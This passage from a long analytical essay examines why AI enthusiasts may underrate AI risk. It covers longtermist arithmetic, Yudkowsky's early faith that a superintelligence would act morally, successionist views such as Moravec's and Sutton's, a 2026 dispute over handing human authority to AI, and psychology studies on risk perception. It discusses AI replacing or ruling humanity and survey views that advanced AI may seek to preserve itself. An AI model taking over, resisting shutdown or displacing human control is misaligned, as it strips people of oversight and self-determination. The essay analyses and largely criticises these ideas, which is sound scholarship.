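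This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but Häggström worries that policymakers will adopt its conclusion without its conditions. The paper's wording makes that easier. It calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that the analogy leaves out everyone who might live later, since one patient's death in surgery does not prevent future people from living.

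Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only cure for ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would make a longer wait better for people now alive, and the paper models a sharp fall in ordinary deaths. But he expects medical trials to be slow and thinks few people will choose cryonics. Another reader pointed out that the gains might go to a few thousand billionaires, in which case the average person would gain almost nothing. Others thought that a badly designed AI, or one that obeyed only its owners, could leave people worse off than dead. These outcomes lower the risk that existing people should accept, but the model leaves them out by assuming that every survivor gains 1,400 healthy years.

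One reader in the discussion supported the person-affecting view, arguing that the way people save money and have fewer children shows little concern for distant generations. The reader cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most people did not think extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity survives. But the same researchers found that people did think extinction uniquely bad when it would mean losing a utopian future. This is some evidence that utopian hopes can make people more worried about extinction, although judging an imaginary disaster is very different from deciding whether to build AI.

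### Objections to very large numbers

Bostrom's 2003 argument became an important source for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists usually argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people today can affect whether and how they live. In practice, longtermists mostly stress existential risks, and many rank AI as the greatest of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for that risk are weak, work on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

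Critics object to multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives. In a later paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. If Earth held a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 lives in total. Cutting the risk by that amount, which is one hundred-millionth, would then be worth 100 million lives. By this reasoning, almost any small chance of preventing extinction outweighs any certain good someone could do today.

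Yudkowsky called an extreme version of the problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an unimaginable number of people in return. However little you believe this, the stranger can promise to save enough lives to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Ignoring every chance below some threshold would solve the problem, but it would also imply that seat belts aren't worth wearing on short trips.

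Longtermists reply that the risk from AI is not tiny. Ord put it at about one in ten over the next century, which is high enough to justify working on it without counting 10^38 simulated people. *Response to Torres' “The Case Against Longtermism”* argues that the case holds even if humanity never leaves Earth and lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, since there would still be trillions of future people. This is a good reply for society as a whole but a weaker one for an individual, whose own work may change the risk by only one part in many millions, though the same is true of voting.

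The objection also does little to restore the case for speed. It challenges longtermists who put existential risk ahead of malaria, since they choose a small chance of saving many lives over a near-certainty of saving a few. But an enthusiast who wants to reach the stars sooner relies on the same vast future. If the size of that future deserves less weight, delay and extinction both become smaller losses.

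Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, makes a moral objection to longtermism that is now part of a broader critique of the ideologies behind AGI. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres argues that longtermism makes the harm from climate change look trivial beside the 10^58 simulated minds in one of Bostrom's later estimates. *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), a Current Affairs interview with Torres, warns in its introduction that people can use promises of "astronomical future value" to rationalise immoral acts in the present.

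Defenders accuse Torres of quoting selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom's statement that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but omits the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom also wrote that mixed ethical views might lead to a different conclusion. Defenders add that people can care about future generations without wanting to colonise space or simulate minds.

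These replies show that a longtermist doesn't have to accept the sacrifice of people now alive. But Torres is right that the arithmetic alone sets no limit on the harm that can be justified. If the future is worth 10^38 lives, no harm on Earth is large enough to outweigh a small improvement in its chances. Any limit has to come from something else, such as a rule against harming people for the sake of a greater good. Someone without such a rule who believed that only their own AI project was safe could use these numbers to excuse almost anything that helped it win.

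### From the goal to the decision to build

Wanting humanity to settle the galaxy isn't enough reason to build AI soon, or even to build it at all. A total utilitarian with that goal should wait if ten years of safety work would lower the risk and nothing else threatened humanity. To favour building now, they would need a further belief, such as that something else threatens humanity in the meantime.

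The belief could be that another disaster is close, as Yudkowsky thought in 1999, that safety work achieves nothing until the AI exists, or that rivals are more dangerous. Suppose a careful group could build superintelligence now with a 10% risk of catastrophe, but if it waits, a careless group will build one in five years with a 30% risk. Building first then cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, which by Bostrom's arithmetic would justify a delay of 200 million years. So the careful group should hurry even though it doesn't mind waiting. However, if both groups think they are the careful one, both will hurry, and each may skip precautions that would have kept its risk at 10%.

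Finally, a belief about the AI's values could favour speed. Bostrom's paper counts the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" as an existential catastrophe, a phrase that could include machines. A utilitarian who expected any superintelligence to fill the galaxy with happy minds would see much less to lose by building one soon, even if those minds replaced humanity.

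## The belief that a smarter machine would be good or could rightly replace us

A utilitarian who would launch any superintelligence, expecting it to fill the galaxy with happy minds, is assuming a lot about its goals. Some early enthusiasts assumed that greater intelligence brings better values, so a superintelligence would do the right thing without anyone designing it to. Successionists think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. People can hold either belief without the other, but both can make safety work seem unnecessary.

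### "As fast as possible"

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list about two web pages that he thought would interest everyone on Earth (*Sites*, 1996). One was a guide to raising human intelligence. The other, *Staring into the Singularity*, argued that nobody can comprehend beings smarter than humans, so it is futile to discuss life after the singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

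Yudkowsky called this meaning "interim" because he did not claim to know the real one. In January 1999 he told the list that he had no idea what the objective morality was, and that if he had known, he would not have been building superintelligences "to clue me in". He reasoned that either some goals have real value or none do. If none do, no choice matters, so people can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If some do, a superintelligence is more likely than a human to find out which. He concluded that people should build one, whatever they value now.

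In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He expected the first enhanced humans or artificial minds to create something smarter still, perhaps within months or days.

### The argument from moral truth

Yudkowsky's confidence in these successors depended on an argument with three steps:

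1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Once it had discovered them, it would act on them.

He defended the third step at most length in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He argued that a seed AI would rewrite itself many times, and that an arbitrary goal, one whose only justification was that somebody had put it there, would have to survive every rewrite. If it faded out once, it would not come back. A goal with good reasons behind it would survive because the AI could work out those reasons again. Since "questions of morality are questions of truth", he thought moral goals would be the ones to last. He gave an 85% chance that there was a point beyond which rational goals were certain to win, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. As evidence, he said that slightly more intelligent humans had long replaced the goals evolution gave them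 with goals of their own.

He did not think this guaranteed human survival. In the same essay he admitted that he hadn't known what "ethical" meant when he once said superintelligences would be ethical, and that the ultimate good might involve breaking humanity down for spare atoms. He listed three questions that would decide people's fate: whether the machines needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would force humans to upgrade. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three.

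The argument gave Yudkowsky a reason to oppose what most people now mean by AI safety. He warned that programming lasting goals into a superintelligence was very unlikely to work, and was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried". A programmer who agreed would try to make the AI as rational as possible and otherwise leave its values alone. This is unusually direct evidence for the steering claim, because a belief about AI led a prominent enthusiast to see work on an AI's goals as a threat.

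But other Extropians rejected the argument almost at once. In December 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) told Bostrom that if something was objectively the moral thing to do, people could rely on superintelligences to do it. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he did not see why this would be impossible above a certain level of intelligence. The next day he added that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and how they intend it to apply, but he still thought its designers had to make use of that ability (Bostrom 1998).

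Brown (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that no human could impose lasting constraints on such a complex, self-modifying system. He concluded that building one was extremely dangerous and asked why anyone should do it. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had left out a third possibility, that a goal can have value for one agent and not for another. If an AI took Fabulich apart for materials, the result might be good for the AI and bad for him, and both judgments would be correct, so he would have no reason to help build it. Another list member thought that people could know something about morality without knowing all of it, so anyone already sure that killing everybody is wrong could rule it out without waiting for a superintelligence.

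All of these objections came from people on a techno-utopian email list, and Bostrom was a leading transhumanist. They shared much of Yudkowsky's hope for the future but not his trust in a smarter machine, so the hope alone can't explain that trust.

### Why knowing what is good may not be enough

The third step is the weak one. A con artist may understand honesty very well and use that knowledge to deceive people. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what morality requires and have no wish to do it.

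AI researchers call the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and ultimate goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent mind could want almost anything. The usual example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. More intelligence would help it find iron, design factories and predict how people will behave. It would learn that people think it wrong to turn their cities into paperclips, and it would expect them to resist, but this knowledge would not make it want fewer paperclips.

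Yudkowsky's point about machines rewriting themselves doesn't show that a smarter machine would be good. Before a machine whose goal is to make paperclips changes itself, it can predict whether the new version would make more of them. A version whose goal was human welfare would make fewer, so the machine has a reason to keep its current goal. Mistakes might still change the goal over many rewrites, but there is no reason to expect them to make it kinder. Human behavior is also evidence against the idea that intelligence makes goals better. People who use contraception still follow desires that evolution gave them, and intelligence has helped them do so without having the children those desires used to produce.

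The best defence of the third step comes from moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it. Some followers of Immanuel Kant add that acting immorally is a failure of reason. On their view, a con artist who sees that lying is wrong and lies anyway is reasoning badly, and a superintelligence would not reason badly.

They may be right about morality, but that would not make the machine safe. The paperclip machine can predict people's moral judgements without making any of its own, just as an atheist can predict what a bishop will say. Even if its indifference counts as irrational, it can still design weapons and factories. A superintelligence is dangerous because it can achieve its goals, and this kind of irrationality does not reduce that ability.

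A more modest defence is that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and people will build only a few of those. An AI trained on human writing might well pick up fairly human values. But those values would then come from its training rather than its intelligence, so how carefully people train it matters a great deal.

The argument also needs a fourth step, that the moral truth favours keeping people alive. Suppose someone is 85% sure that a superintelligence would act on what it found and 90% sure of each of the other three steps. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about a 62% chance of a good result. So Yudkowsky could believe most of the argument and still put the chance of a benevolent superintelligence at 50%, as he did in July 1999.

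Yudkowsky had other reasons for building AI. In March 1999 he called the moral argument a "supplement" to his practical one, which was that humanity would soon destroy itself without help. That September, in *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he wanted to serve the ultimate good and hoped it would turn out to include endless growth for every human being. By November he was worried that his moral logic might lead an AI to do something stupid to the entire universe, even if the logic was sound for a person. He gave up the belief in the early 2000s, when he turned to making AI safe. By 2016 his reversal was complete, and a list of his premises included "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". Responding to the list, the economist Caplan (2016) accepted the first premise and found the second too full of jargon to judge.

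### The advocates of succession

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is the best-known early statement of successionism. Moravec expected robots to learn to maintain, copy and improve themselves, after which human culture could develop without human bodies. He compared the machines to grown children who would support their ageing parents for a while and then leave to seek their fortunes, as humanity faded away. He thought little need be lost, because the machines would remember almost everything about people. He also described how a surgeon might move a human mind into a computer piece by piece, so some people could join the successors. In *Robot* (1999) he suggested that people should give the machines every advantage and bow out when they no longer had anything to contribute.

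The Australian researcher Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines trillions of times more capable than people. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would be willing to kill to prevent it. He expected a war late in this century with billions of deaths. He was torn, but counted himself a Cosmist because he thought creating such beings was worth the risk. He carried on with his research despite this forecast, which counts against the claim that hope made enthusiasts underestimate the danger and supports the claim that it steered them towards building AGI rather than securing it.

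Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is probably the most powerful person said to hold this view, but the evidence is second-hand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing Page argue with Elon Musk at a party in California. By Tegmark's account, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Page also feared that paranoia about AI would delay this. When Musk asked why he was so sure that the machines wouldn't destroy everything people care about, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who treats a life form as inferior just because it is silicon-based. Musk has told much the same story in interviews and gives it as a reason for co-founding OpenAI.

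Both witnesses had a stake in the story. Musk was competing with Google, and he had given $10 million to Tegmark's organisation for AI safety research. Even so, their accounts agree, though neither shows that Page wanted people to die out. In Tegmark's account, Page seems to have believed that free and intelligent machines would turn out well, so he may have seen no conflict between their interests and ours.

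Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued for succession by AI. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient and urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that succession by AI or by enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity or could make everyone stop the research, and that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and go beyond the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

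Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a movement for the fastest possible progress in AI. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared that July under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and later founded the computer-hardware company Extropic. The *Notes* present life, markets and intelligence as products of a physical tendency towards systems that capture and use more energy. They advise people to go along with it and, in contrast to transhumanism, declare no special loyalty to biological life. But the movement's supporters have never agreed on whether people should give way to machines. Marc Andreessen, one of its admirers, wrote in his manifesto that the "techno-capital machine" serves humans.

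### Reasons for and against

Sutton draws a conclusion about what people should welcome from an argument that is mostly about what will happen. Death is certain, but that doesn't make it wrong to put it off or foolish to see a doctor. The prediction is also uncertain. Governments have agreed to restrict some weapons, and a handful of companies make the chips for advanced AI. If enough people believe that nobody can control AI, they will stop trying, which may help make the prediction come true.

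The e/acc argument has a similar gap. Even if physics favours systems that use more energy, that may only make them likely, and people still have to decide whether they want them. A forest fire uses a lot of energy, and nobody thinks we have a duty to help it spread.

Moravec's comparison of AI to children has more emotional force, and it is hard to object to a parent who hopes to be surpassed. But most parents spend years teaching their children how to behave, and would be horrified if their children killed them to take their property. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously should want a great deal of safety work, since it is the closest equivalent to raising an AI well.

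Page's complaint about speciesism is the strongest of these arguments. If a machine can suffer or enjoy its life, it would be unfair to ignore that because it runs on silicon. But it doesn't follow that the machine may replace anyone. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to make room for two happier ones, and since all three are human, their objection to the killing doesn't depend on ranking species.

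The successors might also feel nothing. Nobody knows how to tell whether a computer is conscious. A galaxy full of machines that do brilliant science but have no experiences might contain nothing of value, and humanity would have died out to create it. Most successionists would presumably consider that a catastrophe, as they would a galaxy full of paperclips.

Successionism makes safety work pointless only for supporters who also believe that almost any superintelligence people might build would be a worthy successor. Those who don't believe this have strong reasons to be careful about which one they build. The calculation in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that they should accept a ten-year delay even if it made a good successor only slightly more likely.

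The same reply applies to milder versions of the belief. *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* quotes an exchange in which Michael Druggan calls it "selfish" to prefer that one's own child live. Druggan then says that his ideal is for humans and superintelligence to coexist peacefully, but that something so valuable is worth the risk of extinction. Safety work makes that ideal more likely, and people can still have superintelligence a little later.

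Some defenders of a gradual and peaceful loss of human power compare it to the decline of the aristocracy. Industrialisation took away much of the nobles' influence, but many went on living comfortably, and everyone else gained. The comparison assumes that people would keep their legal rights and incomes after losing power. But aristocrats lost power to other humans, who also needed food and clean air. Drexler's fear of a state that no longer needs its people applies here too, since a government could raise money from AI companies instead of its citizens.

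### Who counts as a successionist

Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" hides a wider problem. Torres distinguishes people who want an independent AI to displace humanity from those who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Many in the second group strongly oppose the first. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", on the grounds that powerful posthumans would see ordinary people as useless consumers of resources and would not keep them around for long.

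This is a reasonable fear, but it is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and many transhumanists neither share it nor want it to come true. A world where people freely choose to upgrade themselves is morally very different from one where a machine kills them. Torres has a stronger case in warning that the first could lead to the second. Moravec offered both futures in the same book, and Yudkowsky's phrase "become or create our successors" covered both.

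The overlap also makes public statements hard to interpret. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts up a larger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. The post doesn't say what should happen to humanity afterwards, but it is surprising coming from Musk, who says he fell out with Page over this question.

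It isn't clear how common successionism is among AI researchers. Researchers in the best-known surveys estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but their answers don't show whether they would object to it. A researcher who says 5% may find that risk horrifying or acceptable. A handful of famous advocates don't show how common the view is either, because people with startling opinions get more attention than people who find the question absurd.

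Some reports from inside the industry concern the loss of human control, not extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was better than everyone dying, and he saw no other option. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there thought the same, though these are one newcomer's impressions. The man sounds more resigned than enthusiastic, and so do the people who share the "silent consensus" that Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson (2026), Ball said that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. OpenAI published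 the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were the author's own.

### The dispute of November 2026

A week later the argument became a public quarrel between companies. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making to superintelligent AI. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should, if it could do so safely. They reasoned that once AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it authority would be irrational or even unethical. They compared this to self-driving cars, which they thought people should use once the cars were statistically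 safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that where lives and safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

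Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called handing over government "a terrible idea" and described his view of automating tasks as "mixed", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He thought people might need to limit how far AI builds the next AI without supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had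 not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Rival executives had already publicly supported human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human agency "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. All of these companies sell systems that do more and more work without a person checking each step, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before, so all four executives had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

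Amodei's distinction is sensible but leaves hard cases in the middle. Self-driving cars are a good example of a task because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, officials can count them, and a company can recall a faulty model. People disagree about what a tax system or a court is for, so they have no agreed measure of whether an AI would run one better. And a society that gives decisions to machines one at a time, each for a good reason, could lose the ability to take them back even though it never voted to give up government.

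According to Mills, Anthropic's staff want people to survive and benefit, and they stress that any handover must be safe, which separates their view from successionism. It also differs from the young Yudkowsky's faith in intelligence, because they would trust an AI on the grounds that people had trained and tested it. That makes safety work more important, since a mistake might be impossible to undo. Their position still resembles Yudkowsky's in one respect. He wanted to build a superintelligence to tell him what was good, and anyone who lets an AI decide because it knows best will find it hard to say when the AI is wrong.

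## How hope and group loyalty lower the estimate of danger

People can also underrate a danger because they like a technology or dislike those who warn about it, even if they have no theory about what superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) is the most detailed first-person account of this by an early AI enthusiast.

### Builders and obstructors

Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* when he was nine. He grew up seeing history as a battle that people had to keep fighting, between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and those who had opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth. He seems to have most disliked the people in between, who set up committees and said technology was good if properly regulated. He called them "pretenders to Deep Wisdom" and assumed that anyone who mentioned risks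 alongside benefits wanted either easy applause or a ban.

This made it hard for Yudkowsky to change his mind, because any doubt about charging ahead felt like joining the pretenders. Separately, hope led him to treat humanity's future as something nobody could lose, even though he was careful with his own life and reluctant even to learn to drive. Pournelle had warned repeatedly that in space, one carelessly sealed pressure suit is fatal. Yudkowsky writes that the warning didn't seem important because in novels that sort of thing rarely happened to the main character. He blames his own hopeful reading for this, not Pournelle.

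In 1997 or 1998 he argued about whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought defence would be easy and talked of unbreakable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that people could not even secure their computer networks. By the end, he had noticed for the first time that everyone might die. He told himself, "I must have been too emotionally attached to the benefits I expected."

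But he didn't revisit the conclusions he had reached while overlooking this. He decided to develop AI at full speed, as he had already planned, "but now, with a different reason", which was to have it arrive before nanotechnology. That reason became the central argument of *The Plan to Singularity*.

This is one man's memory from about ten years after the event, and he admits that he doesn't really remember how he missed the danger. He was also writing to teach readers to reason better, and he judged his younger self by psychological research he had learned about since, so his story is not independent evidence for that research. The order of events does fit the record. In November 1996 he was already telling people to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and by 1999 he was giving nanotechnology as the reason for the hurry. But the record can't show that hope kept him from noticing the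 danger, because he may simply never have thought seriously about human extinction, like many teenagers.

Once he had noticed the danger, he rated it extremely high. His hopes may have delayed the discovery, but they did not keep his estimate low afterwards, though he kept the plan. Loyalty to other enthusiasts did not permanently hide the danger from him either. He found it because he enjoyed looking for flaws in their arguments.

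In 2008 he still thought his childhood view of the obstructors was mostly right. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One reader objected that this leaves out the useless or harmful medicines that nobody tries to sell because regulators would reject them. More importantly for AI, another reader pointed out that an unsafe steam engine might kill dozens of people, so the history of such machines is a poor guide to technologies that can do far more damage.

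A third reader, Brian Jaress, learned about many particular cases before he thought of "technology" as a single thing to call good or bad. Yudkowsky, by contrast, started with the general judgment. Psychologists have studied how such judgments affect people's estimates of risk.

### Liking a technology and fearing it less

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or useful something is by how they feel about it overall. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, while people who disliked it did the opposite. In reality, risk and benefit should be unrelated or tend to rise together, because people usually ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless.

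Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether changing people's judgement of a technology's risks would change their judgement of its benefits, and vice versa. Just over 210 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each group's texts described only high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't discuss benefits.

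Individual trials varied a lot around the averages. The texts had their intended direct effect in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the wrong way 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the same texts and a better statistical method, and the main result held up:

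| What the text described | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk fell by 0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

Reading about a technology's benefits made people rate it as less risky, by a little over half a point on a ten-point scale. Reading that its benefits were small did not make them rate it as more risky. Warnings caused the largest change, which was to lower people's ratings of the benefits. So if enthusiasts are likely to underrate the dangers of AI, people who dwell on the dangers are at least as likely to underrate its benefits.

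Neither experiment proved that feelings cause the effect. Someone who reads that nuclear power supplies much of a country's electricity might reasonably infer that it can't be very dangerous, or the authorities would have shut it down. Efendic and colleagues accept that this kind of inference might explain the effect. It could not justify underestimating the danger of AGI, because nobody had ever used AGI.

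The danger claim also requires that people who hoped for more from AI feared it less than others did. In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and alcohol, and gave about half of them only five seconds for each rating. For each item, they checked whether the students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. The average correlation (0 means no relationship, −1 a perfect inverse one) was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among those with no time limit.

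These numbers are rough because they come from so few students. They suggest that liking something affects quick judgements most, so the effect may have been weaker among the Extropians, who argued about AI for years. But people judging the danger of cars can draw on experience and accident statistics, while the Extropians had nothing like that to correct a first impression of superintelligence.

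### The same facts, different conclusions

Loyalty could distort a person's judgement even if they had no strong feelings about the technology. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue that people accept or reject claims about risk partly according to how they think society should work, a tendency they call cultural cognition. An individualist may resist the claim that a product is dangerous because it would justify restricting the market, while someone who resents industry as a source of inequality may believe the same claim too readily.

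In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this on 1,862 American adults in December 2006. About four in five had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Roughly 1,500 read only a brief, neutral description of it. The others also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from inhaling tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

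The researchers sorted people by two questionnaires. One separated individualists from communitarians, who put the group's interests first. The other separated people who accept social hierarchy from egalitarians. The average answers were:

| Outlook | Neutral description only | Benefits and risks as well |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
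| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The extra information barely changed the overall average, but it made people with different outlooks disagree more. The changes were small, about a sixth of one step on the scale, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted difference to count as significant. The published article, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), reached the same conclusion.

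It isn't clear which of the experiment's groups the Extropians belonged to. They were certainly individualists, but they had little respect for established authority, which may place them with the egalitarian individualists, who hardly differed between conditions. The experiment's paragraphs were about stain-resistant clothes, sunscreen and surveillance devices, not the self-copying assemblers that worried Drexler. The experiment makes it plausible that political outlook affected how enthusiasts heard warnings, but it can't show how strongly.

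Among people who read only the neutral description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Those familiar with it were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and gay marriage, which reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused. Kahan and colleagues concluded that an existing outlook, including individualism, led people both to learn about nanotechnology and to approve of it. The first people to read about AGI may have been unusual in the same way.

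Other researchers have had trouble reproducing one of Kahan's later findings. In 2013 he and three colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers interpreted politically charged data with more bias than others did, as if they used their skill to defend what they already believed. This effect, "motivated numeracy", would fit the story of clever enthusiasts who talked themselves into building something dangerous. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found that people in general reasoned in a biased way, but not that numerate people were more biased. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that the two studies differed in important respects, including the number and variety of participants, so nobody should call the result a failure to replicate. His objection was reasonable, but *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists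 four other papers that did not find the effect, as well as a 2023 study that took account of concerns about earlier replications and did not find it either.

These failures leave no good reason to think the enthusiasts' intelligence made them more biased than other people, though they do not directly concern the nanotechnology experiment. Yudkowsky concluded only that he had been well above average at reasoning and that this had not been enough to protect him.

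### What AI researchers think of the danger

AI researchers' attitudes to AGI are also correlated with their views of its dangers, even though they know far more about AI than students know about food preservatives. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when people should build it: never, eventually, soon or as fast as possible.

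Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. For the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. The people who wanted AGI soon therefore leaned only slightly towards trusting the off switch, while those who never wanted it firmly rejected the idea.

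Field saw two clusters of belief. Some people thought of AI as a tool that would have no goals of its own, and they tended to want it sooner and to think others exaggerated the risks. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted more caution. But Field did not ask about hopes of utopia, and a person who pictures AGI as a tool may want it soon for ordinary reasons, such as better software.

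The answers also differed by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

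Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, and fewer than twenty worked in industry. The comparison is therefore tentative, but industry respondents trusted the off switch no more than academics did and were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

The table also suggests that much of the calm among AI researchers had little to do with hope. Of the whole sample, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. Safety researchers were the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and they were by far the most worried. Like the safety researchers, the early enthusiasts took AGI seriously, and they did so when most of the field didn't. Believing that AI will become extremely powerful can raise both a person's hopes and their fears.

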